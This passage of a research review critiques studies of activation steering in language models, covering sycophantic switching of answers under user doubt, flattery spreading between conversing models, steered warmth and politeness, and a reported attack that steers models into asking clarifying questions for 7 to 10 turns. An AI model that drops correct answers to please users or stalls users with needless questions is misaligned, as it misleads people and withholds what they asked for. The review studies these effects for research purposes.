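We can also use these counts to check whether Llama simply became stubborn. Without steering, it would have corrected 20 of its 79 wrong answers after the objection, and with steering 18 of 80. Steering therefore seems to have halved the harmful changes while barely reducing the helpful ones. This is the best evidence among these studies that steering can make a model firmer without making it ignore corrections, although the user only expressed doubt and never gave a reason.

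The effect was smaller on other questions. On MMLU, head steering lowered Llama's rate of harmful switches from 63.9% to 58.8%, about the same as the system prompt (58.3%). On a set of science questions, steering lowered the rate from 53.4% to 46.7%, and the prompt to 49.6%.

Genadi and colleagues found that while Gemma wrote its second answer, the heads that best signalled sycophancy attended mostly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, whereas other heads spread their attention over the whole dialogue. Steering those heads may therefore weaken the objection's influence. The effect might last if later objections act through the same heads, but every conversation in the study contained only one objection.

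### Vectors for a skeptic and a judge

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) found that residual-stream steering worked well on a different kind of sycophancy. In its test, the user states an opinion on a philosophical question and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. The score is the log-probability of the matching answer minus that of the other, so a lower score means less agreement.

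They compared a vector targeting sycophancy, built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, with vectors that the Assistant Axis researchers had made for roles such as a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. The role vectors weren't designed to reduce sycophancy, but on average these three reduced it 68% as much as the targeted vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

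Much of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Random vectors of the same strength as the targeted vector lowered the score by 1.10 on average, more than half of the targeted vector's 1.97. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect, so its 68% figure is better evidence that the roles themselves matter.

A vector can also lower the score without changing many answers. In Qwen, the judge vector lowered the score by 1.70, almost as much as the targeted vector (1.97), but it lowered the share of agreeing answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the targeted vector. Most of the judge vector's effect was on how strongly the model preferred an answer, which a user wouldn't notice.

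The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted one, with cosine similarities below 0.17, so steering in quite different directions can reduce agreement. The role vectors' names are a poor guide to their effects. A scientist vector and a contrarian vector reduced agreement in Gemma when the researchers added them, but in Qwen the researchers had to subtract them to reduce agreement.

Disagreeing with a philosopher is harmless if the model still accepts facts. With either the skeptic or the judge vector, Qwen answered correctly on all 16 simple factual claims, eight true and eight false. The test was small and easy, and the user never pushed back.

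### Why the sycophancy results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from when researchers read the activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues read them at the end of the model's reply, after it had agreed or disagreed. Aamir and Bin Adil read them before the reply began, so their vector had to predict what the model would do. When Vennemeyer and colleagues moved the reading point two tokens back from the end in a check on Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.68 for arithmetic and from 1.00 to 0.56 for general claims.

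The same point may explain why Genadi and colleagues' nearly perfect classifier steered badly. Their labelled examples included the model's second answer, which often opened with an apology when the model gave way. If the classifier read activations from that answer, it could have succeeded by detecting the apology. Steering against signs of an apology wouldn't necessarily stop the model from giving way.

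Where researchers steer also matters, at least for "are you sure?" objections, where steering attention heads worked and steering the residual stream didn't. But location can't be the whole explanation, because Kelkar and colleagues and Vennemeyer and colleagues both changed behaviour by steering the residual stream. In their tests, the question already included the user's view when the model first answered. To give in to pushback, the model has to abandon an answer it has already given, and that answer is still in the context as a reason to hold firm against the objection. The two situations may therefore depend on different processes inside the model.

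Model size is another possible explanation. The two models without a usable direction have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, while those in the persona study have 27 and 32 billion. To settle the question, someone would have to test both kinds of sycophancy on the same models and steer both the heads and the residual stream. Residual-stream steering can make a model agree less with a stated opinion, but none of these studies shows that it helps a model hold out longer against repeated objections.

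### Groups of models that drift together

Sycophancy could also do harm when models talk to each other. If each model tends to accept what the last one said, the group might settle on a few ideas and stop exploring. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering against sycophancy prevents this.

In their basic set-up, three copies of a model talked for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no topic or task. A separate model converted each block of ten rounds into a vector representing its meaning, and the researchers measured the cosine distance between blocks. The groups kept using new words, but the meaning stayed close to where it began, which the researchers call semantic collapse. In runs of 1,000 rounds, the average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192.

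On the same six discussion questions and with the same amount of text, people on Reddit moved further from the opening than the models did, with an average distance of 0.507 compared with 0.367. But "collapse" may be too strong a word for what happened within a run, because a measure of how varied the text was at any one time, on a scale from 0.1 to 1, fell only from 0.716 to 0.696 between the first and last thirds. The effective number of topics fell more clearly, from 2.4 early on to 1.6 at the end.

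To test steering, the researchers made a mean-difference vector from survey questions in which one answer matched the user's stance and the other didn't. Subtracting it at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B lowered the model's average preference for the matching answer by nearly 60%, from 1.529 to 0.632 in log-probability. They then ran the group conversation three times for 200 rounds with the steered models. Steering didn't change how close the conversations stayed to their starting points or to each other.

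### The wrong cause or a measure that did not carry over

Kong and colleagues conclude that sycophancy probably doesn't drive the convergence. Their strongest evidence is a control in which a single model continued from its own earlier text. The meaning of its text levelled off in a similar way, although there was nobody else in the conversation to agree with.

Models may reinforce whatever is already common in their context. In Llama-3-8B, some of the attention heads that became more active over the conversation behaved like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make the words that followed it more likely. In 61% of 759 cases where such a head pointed to an earlier continuation, that continuation was the model's most probable next token. This fits the repetition loops that steered models fell into over twenty turns. The evidence is only correlational,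 because the researchers did not switch off the heads to see whether the conversation would become more varied.

The steering may also have failed to reduce sycophancy within the group. The researchers measured its effect on survey questions with a single answer, and they don't report whether the steered models agreed with each other less often. Even on the survey, the steered model still preferred to agree. Steering reduced the matching answer from about 4.6 times as likely as the other (a log-probability difference of 1.529) to about 1.9 times as likely (0.632). Doubling the steering strength would have lowered this to 1.3 times, but it also made the model's open-ended text brittle and contrarian.

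Unlike the survey, the group conversations also had no set topic, so the models may rarely have stated opinions that another could flatter. The conversations were also much longer, at 200 rounds, and the steering effect could have faded before the end. In the DIAL experiment, a steered concept weakened within ten turns.

The single-model control makes a different cause more likely, because it shows that convergence can happen without another speaker to flatter. Sycophancy could still be an extra cause in groups, and three runs could easily miss a small improvement. Counting how often each model endorsed the previous speaker, with and without steering, would help distinguish these explanations. If endorsements fell but convergence stayed the same, sycophancy would be the wrong target. If endorsements didn't fall, the experiment would provide little evidence about sycophancy in groups, but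 considerable evidence of the survey score's limits.

Another intervention in the study shows that a single score can be misleading. The researchers trained Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning to move away from what it had said before. The transcripts degenerated into nonsense, but the nonsense differed from run to run, so the runs scored as more different from each other, which looked like success.

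### What the conversations settle into

Models can converge on something other than an opinion. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies ended up in a region of meaning and style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. They call such a region an attractor, after the term for a state that a physical system settles into from many starting points. The regions also appeared when the models had no sides to defend.

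They then paired different models. The two models' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano matched most closely, with the distance between them shrinking by 68%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. GPT-4.1 nano moved on average 67% of the way towards its partner's usual region, and Claude Haiku only 27%. Both also moved a long way in other directions, so a mixed conversation isn't simply a blend of two styles.

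An LLM judge scored the debates for traits such as agreement, flattery and comments about the conversation itself. Claude Haiku made far more of these comments than any other model when it debated itself, and its partners also began to make more of them. Partners of Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. Ko and Geiping also describe an extreme case that Anthropic reported, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to strings of symbols.

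Opinions followed a different pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they started on, and GPT sometimes came to support the statement it was supposed to oppose. Grok kept strongly supporting the statement throughout, even as its replies grew more like its opponent's in other respects.

This may also explain why steering had no effect in the group experiment. The steering vector came from answers that matched or opposed a user's stance, but much of what spreads between models is style, including flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement have nearly perpendicular directions and that steering one hardly changes the other, so a vector against agreement could leave flattery in place. Ko and Geiping did not steer any of their models. Researchers could use their set-up to steer one model in a pair away from praise and measure whether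 its unsteered partner also becomes less flattering.

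## Empathy and bargaining with steering switched on and off

An early steered reply stays in the transcript, so it could influence later replies even after steering stops. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) tested this in *From Passive to Persuasive* by switching steering on and off between replies. They used their method, STAR, to make Llama-3.1-8B supportive in personal chats and cooperative when haggling over second-hand goods. They conclude that STAR's effects "persist and compound across turns".

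### Choosing where to steer

STAR begins by looking for the layer and token positions that matter most for a behaviour, using a technique called attribution patching. One of the paper's prompts is "Person A: The floods destroyed entire villages. Person B: That's". A sympathetic model should continue with "devastating". The researchers pair this kind of prompt with one that has an insensitive ending, such as "fine", and then work through four steps:

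1. They run the model on both prompts and record its activations.
2. In the insensitive run, they measure how much the model prefers the sympathetic word to the insensitive one.
3. For each activation, they estimate how much this preference would change if they replaced the activation with its counterpart from the sympathetic run.
4. They add up the estimates for each layer and choose the layer with the highest total.

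Making every replacement separately would take thousands of runs, so they estimate the effects from a single calculation of the gradient, which is how fast the preference changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = (sympathetic activation − insensitive activation) × gradient

If an activation is 3 in the sympathetic run and 1 in the insensitive run, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.8.

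For emotional support, this pointed to layer 2 of 32 and the last 15 tokens of a 50-token prompt. Chebrolu and colleagues infer that empathy depends on the immediate conversation. But the first 35 tokens were instructions, and if these were the same in both prompts, their activations were identical too, because a token can't attend to later ones. The estimated effect of those tokens would then be zero, whatever role the instructions play.

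The researchers then made a mean-difference vector from at least 11 supportive and 11 dismissive texts and added it at the chosen layer and positions. At the strength they used for emotional dialogue, a classifier's positive-sentiment score rose from 0.50 to 0.92 and perplexity rose from 18 to 55.

STAR did better than "global" steering, which added the same vector at every layer and every token. The result is less impressive because ordinary mean-difference steering usually edits one layer.

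### Four schedules for two replies

In the conversation tests, Mistral-7B played either a seller or a friend with a problem, and Llama played the buyer or the supportive friend. Mistral wrote three messages and Llama wrote two. The researchers steered both of Llama's replies, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| Comparison | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Steered at first or never | Does a steered reply affect the next one after steering stops? |
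| Steered throughout or only later | Does an earlier steered reply make later steering stronger? |
| Steered only later or never | Can steering change a conversation already under way? |
| Steered throughout or only at first | Does it help to leave steering on? |

To test for carry-over, the researchers would need to score Llama's second reply separately. If they average both replies, a conversation steered at first will score higher than an unsteered one just because its first reply was warmer. They describe both scoring individual turns and combining scores over whole dialogues, but their main results don't separate the second reply from the first.

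Carry-over could come from the other speaker, Mistral, as well as from the text and cache of Llama's first reply. Mistral might share more after a warm message, which would give Llama more to respond to warmly. The researchers made this more likely by telling Mistral to open up if its friend was supportive and to become reserved if the friend was cold.

Chebrolu and colleagues propose "representational momentum", in which the steered direction persists because the model attends to earlier context. Their experiment can't show whether this happens or Llama is just imitating its own earlier text. Inserting an equally warm first reply written without steering would help to separate the two explanations.

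### A large politeness gain with and without steering

The main evidence that the effect of steering compounds over a conversation comes from automatic scores on conversations that began with real text messages. The researchers measured politeness as the share of replies that expressed gratitude. That share rose by about 0.021 in the single-reply test and by about 0.46 over several turns, and they interpret this roughly twentyfold difference as a sign of compounding.

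However, the conversations without any steering improved too. The share of positive replies rose from 0.33 in the baseline to about 0.78, whether the researchers steered throughout or never steered. Politeness rose from 0.19 to between 0.64 and 0.68, and this range seems to cover both conditions. If it does, steering can account for at most 0.04 of the gain, and possibly none of it. The 0.04 upper limit is about twice the single-reply effect.

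The baseline was a separate condition from the never-steered conversations, so something other than the vector must have caused most of the rise. The researchers may have produced the baseline replies differently. The 0.46 therefore doesn't measure the effect of steering, and we can learn little about compounding by comparing it with 0.021.

Gratitude is also an odd measure of support, since the person with the problem usually has more reason to say thank you. A score based on empathy-related words, such as those about listening and helping, fell very slightly over several turns.

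### What human raters noticed

Three people rated 200 replies from the emotional dialogues without knowing which ones came from a steered model. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on content, fit with the conversation, emotional tone and naturalness. The table shows the average of the four scores.

| Condition | Overall rating | Replies rated |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply, steered | 3.53 | 46 |
| Single reply, unsteered | 2.54 | 13 |
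| Single reply, prompt asking for empathy | 2.20 | 12 |
| Several turns, steered throughout | 3.44 | 38 |
| Several turns, steered only at first | 3.37 | 20 |
| Several turns, steered only later | 3.16 | 20 |
| Several turns, never steered | 3.08 | 24 |
| Several turns, prompt asking for empathy | 3.21 | 10 |

The multi-turn ratings are in the order we would expect if steering helped and its effect carried over, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The gap between steering throughout and never steering is 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.38, so the true difference could plausibly be from −0.4 to 1.1. If ratings vary as much in a larger sample, the researchers would need about 260 replies per condition to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size.

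They attribute the lack of significant results partly to a strict correction for making 50 comparisons. But only one of the 50 was significant even before the correction, and chance alone would produce two or three on average if the comparisons were independent.

The averages also show no sign of compounding. Compared with never steering, steering only the first reply raised the rating by 0.29, and steering only the second raised it by 0.08. Steering both raised it by 0.36, close to the 0.37 expected if the two effects add up. The advantage of steered over unsteered replies was also smaller over several turns than in single replies, where it was 0.99. The 0.99 difference was not significant after correction, although steered single replies scored significantly higher than prompted ones.

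Some steered replies were warm but out of place. When one person answered a question about who they were sledding with, the model wrote, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." Other replies copied the model's previous message word for word or invented an unrelated story.

The raters agreed less about replies in longer conversations than about single replies, and least about whether a reply contradicted itself. They also recorded whether each reply contradicted the earlier dialogue. This is closer to a test of consistency, but the researchers left it out of the overall rating.

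### Politer haggling at much the same price

The negotiation test gives clearer evidence that steering changed the model's wording, because the researchers directly compared steered and unsteered conversations, using 515 listings from a collection of Craigslist negotiations. The table shows the percentage of buyer replies with each feature, followed by the two outcomes. A positive saving means the buyer paid less than the price recorded in the original negotiation.

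| | Never | Only later | Only at first | Throughout | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 18 | 44 | 39 | 51 | 38 |
| Indirect requests | 12 | 39 | 26 | 45 | 27 |
| Apologies | 10 | 28 | 19 | 36 | 20 |
| Direct language | 47 | 26 | 35 | 21 | 30 |
| Agreement rate | 4.80 | 4.80 | – | 6.64 | 4.08 |
| Saving (%) | 0.25 | 0.38 | – | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Steering throughout made the buyer much more polite than no steering, and somewhat more polite than a prompt asking for skilled, courteous bargaining. Steering only the first reply also made the buyer more polite, but no more than the prompt did. If these figures cover both buyer replies, the effect of steering only the first could come entirely from that reply. If they cover only the second, the effect carried over substantially, though it was weaker than the effect of steering the second reply itself.

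Steering both replies did not significantly change the wording compared with steering only the second. In an appendix, Chebrolu and colleagues conclude from this that steering "does not compound or suppress across turns", which contradicts the claim in their main text. They add that the wording may already have had little room to change further. They also describe the conditions in the appendix as steering one or both agents, although they state in the methods section that only Llama received the vector.

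The outcomes changed much less than the wording. On a $150 item, the average saving would rise from about $0.38 without steering to $1.07 with steering throughout, but the difference is not significant. If the agreement rates are percentages, steering raised the number of deals from about 25 to 34 out of 515, but that difference is not significant either.

In the single-reply test, steering significantly lowered the price, from 0.31% above the recorded price without steering to 0.52% below it, a difference of about $1.25 on a $150 item. But the steered model didn't do significantly better than the prompted one, which saved 0.40%.

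The test was a weak measure of negotiation outcomes. The researchers looked for words of agreement in the seller's last message, which came after only two buyer replies, so many negotiations may have stopped before the parties could reach a deal. The agreement rates are also hard to reconcile with an earlier test of steering strengths, where the rate reached 0.78.

This vector wouldn't necessarily save the buyer money. In the example the researchers used to generate the others, the cooperative buyer suggests about $70 and the uncooperative one refuses to go above $60. A vector made from such examples might encourage higher offers as well as more polite ones. To get the buyer a lower price, a developer may need to steer towards better bargaining and measure politeness separately.

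Courtesy may still help in other negotiations. MIT Sloan describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which agents designed to be warm did better than cold ones. The warm agents may also have used different strategies, so the result doesn't show that adding warmth to an existing agent would improve its deals.

### Four weeks with a steered companion

Ratings of short transcripts can't show whether a warmer model is better for the person talking to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested steered warmth on real users in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

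The researchers trained a steering vector that made the model act as if it wanted a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotion and claiming to have had experiences. They randomly assigned people to one of five steering strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). At 0, the model was unsteered. In an earlier test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with steering strength, while coherence showed no significant trend.

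After the first conversation, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had become less interested in the warm models and had begun to like the cold ones more. People may have got used to the warmth; the steering itself probably didn't fade. Ratings were no different between participants whose model could use their earlier chats and those whose model couldn't, so a build-up of old context is an unlikely explanation.

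People became more attached to the warmer models, however. They reported being sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. They were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. But they found the warm models no more helpful, and after four weeks their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with the cold models.

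A developer who chose a steering strength from first-day ratings would therefore choose a warm model, and would miss that its appeal later fell while people's attachment to it grew. Engagement and attachment peaked at a steering strength of 0.5, and people liked the model less at full strength. As with the sledding reply, too much warmth can put people off even when the text is coherent.

The size of the trial makes these results much stronger than those from STAR's small samples. But Kirk and colleagues studied many short conversations, so their results don't show whether warmth would last through one long conversation. They chose steering partly because users can talk a model out of its instructions, but they had no group with a prompted model, so the trial doesn't show that steering works better than a prompt.

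### Replies that keep a conversation going

Steering can also lengthen a conversation. In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) steered four models towards asking clarifying questions. The models took about one reply to answer a user's query without steering, and roughly 7 to 10 with it. The researchers present this as a security risk because longer conversations cost more to run.

A clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request, so a judge reading a single reply that asks one might give it a high score. The problem appears only when the user has answered several questions and still doesn't have what they asked for. Counting the replies needed to finish the task would reveal this problem.

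Another language model played the user and kept responding until it judged the query answered or reached a fixed limit. Many real users would give up sooner, without an answer. A developer who steers a model to be more attentive or curious should therefore record how many users get an answer, as well as how many replies it takes.
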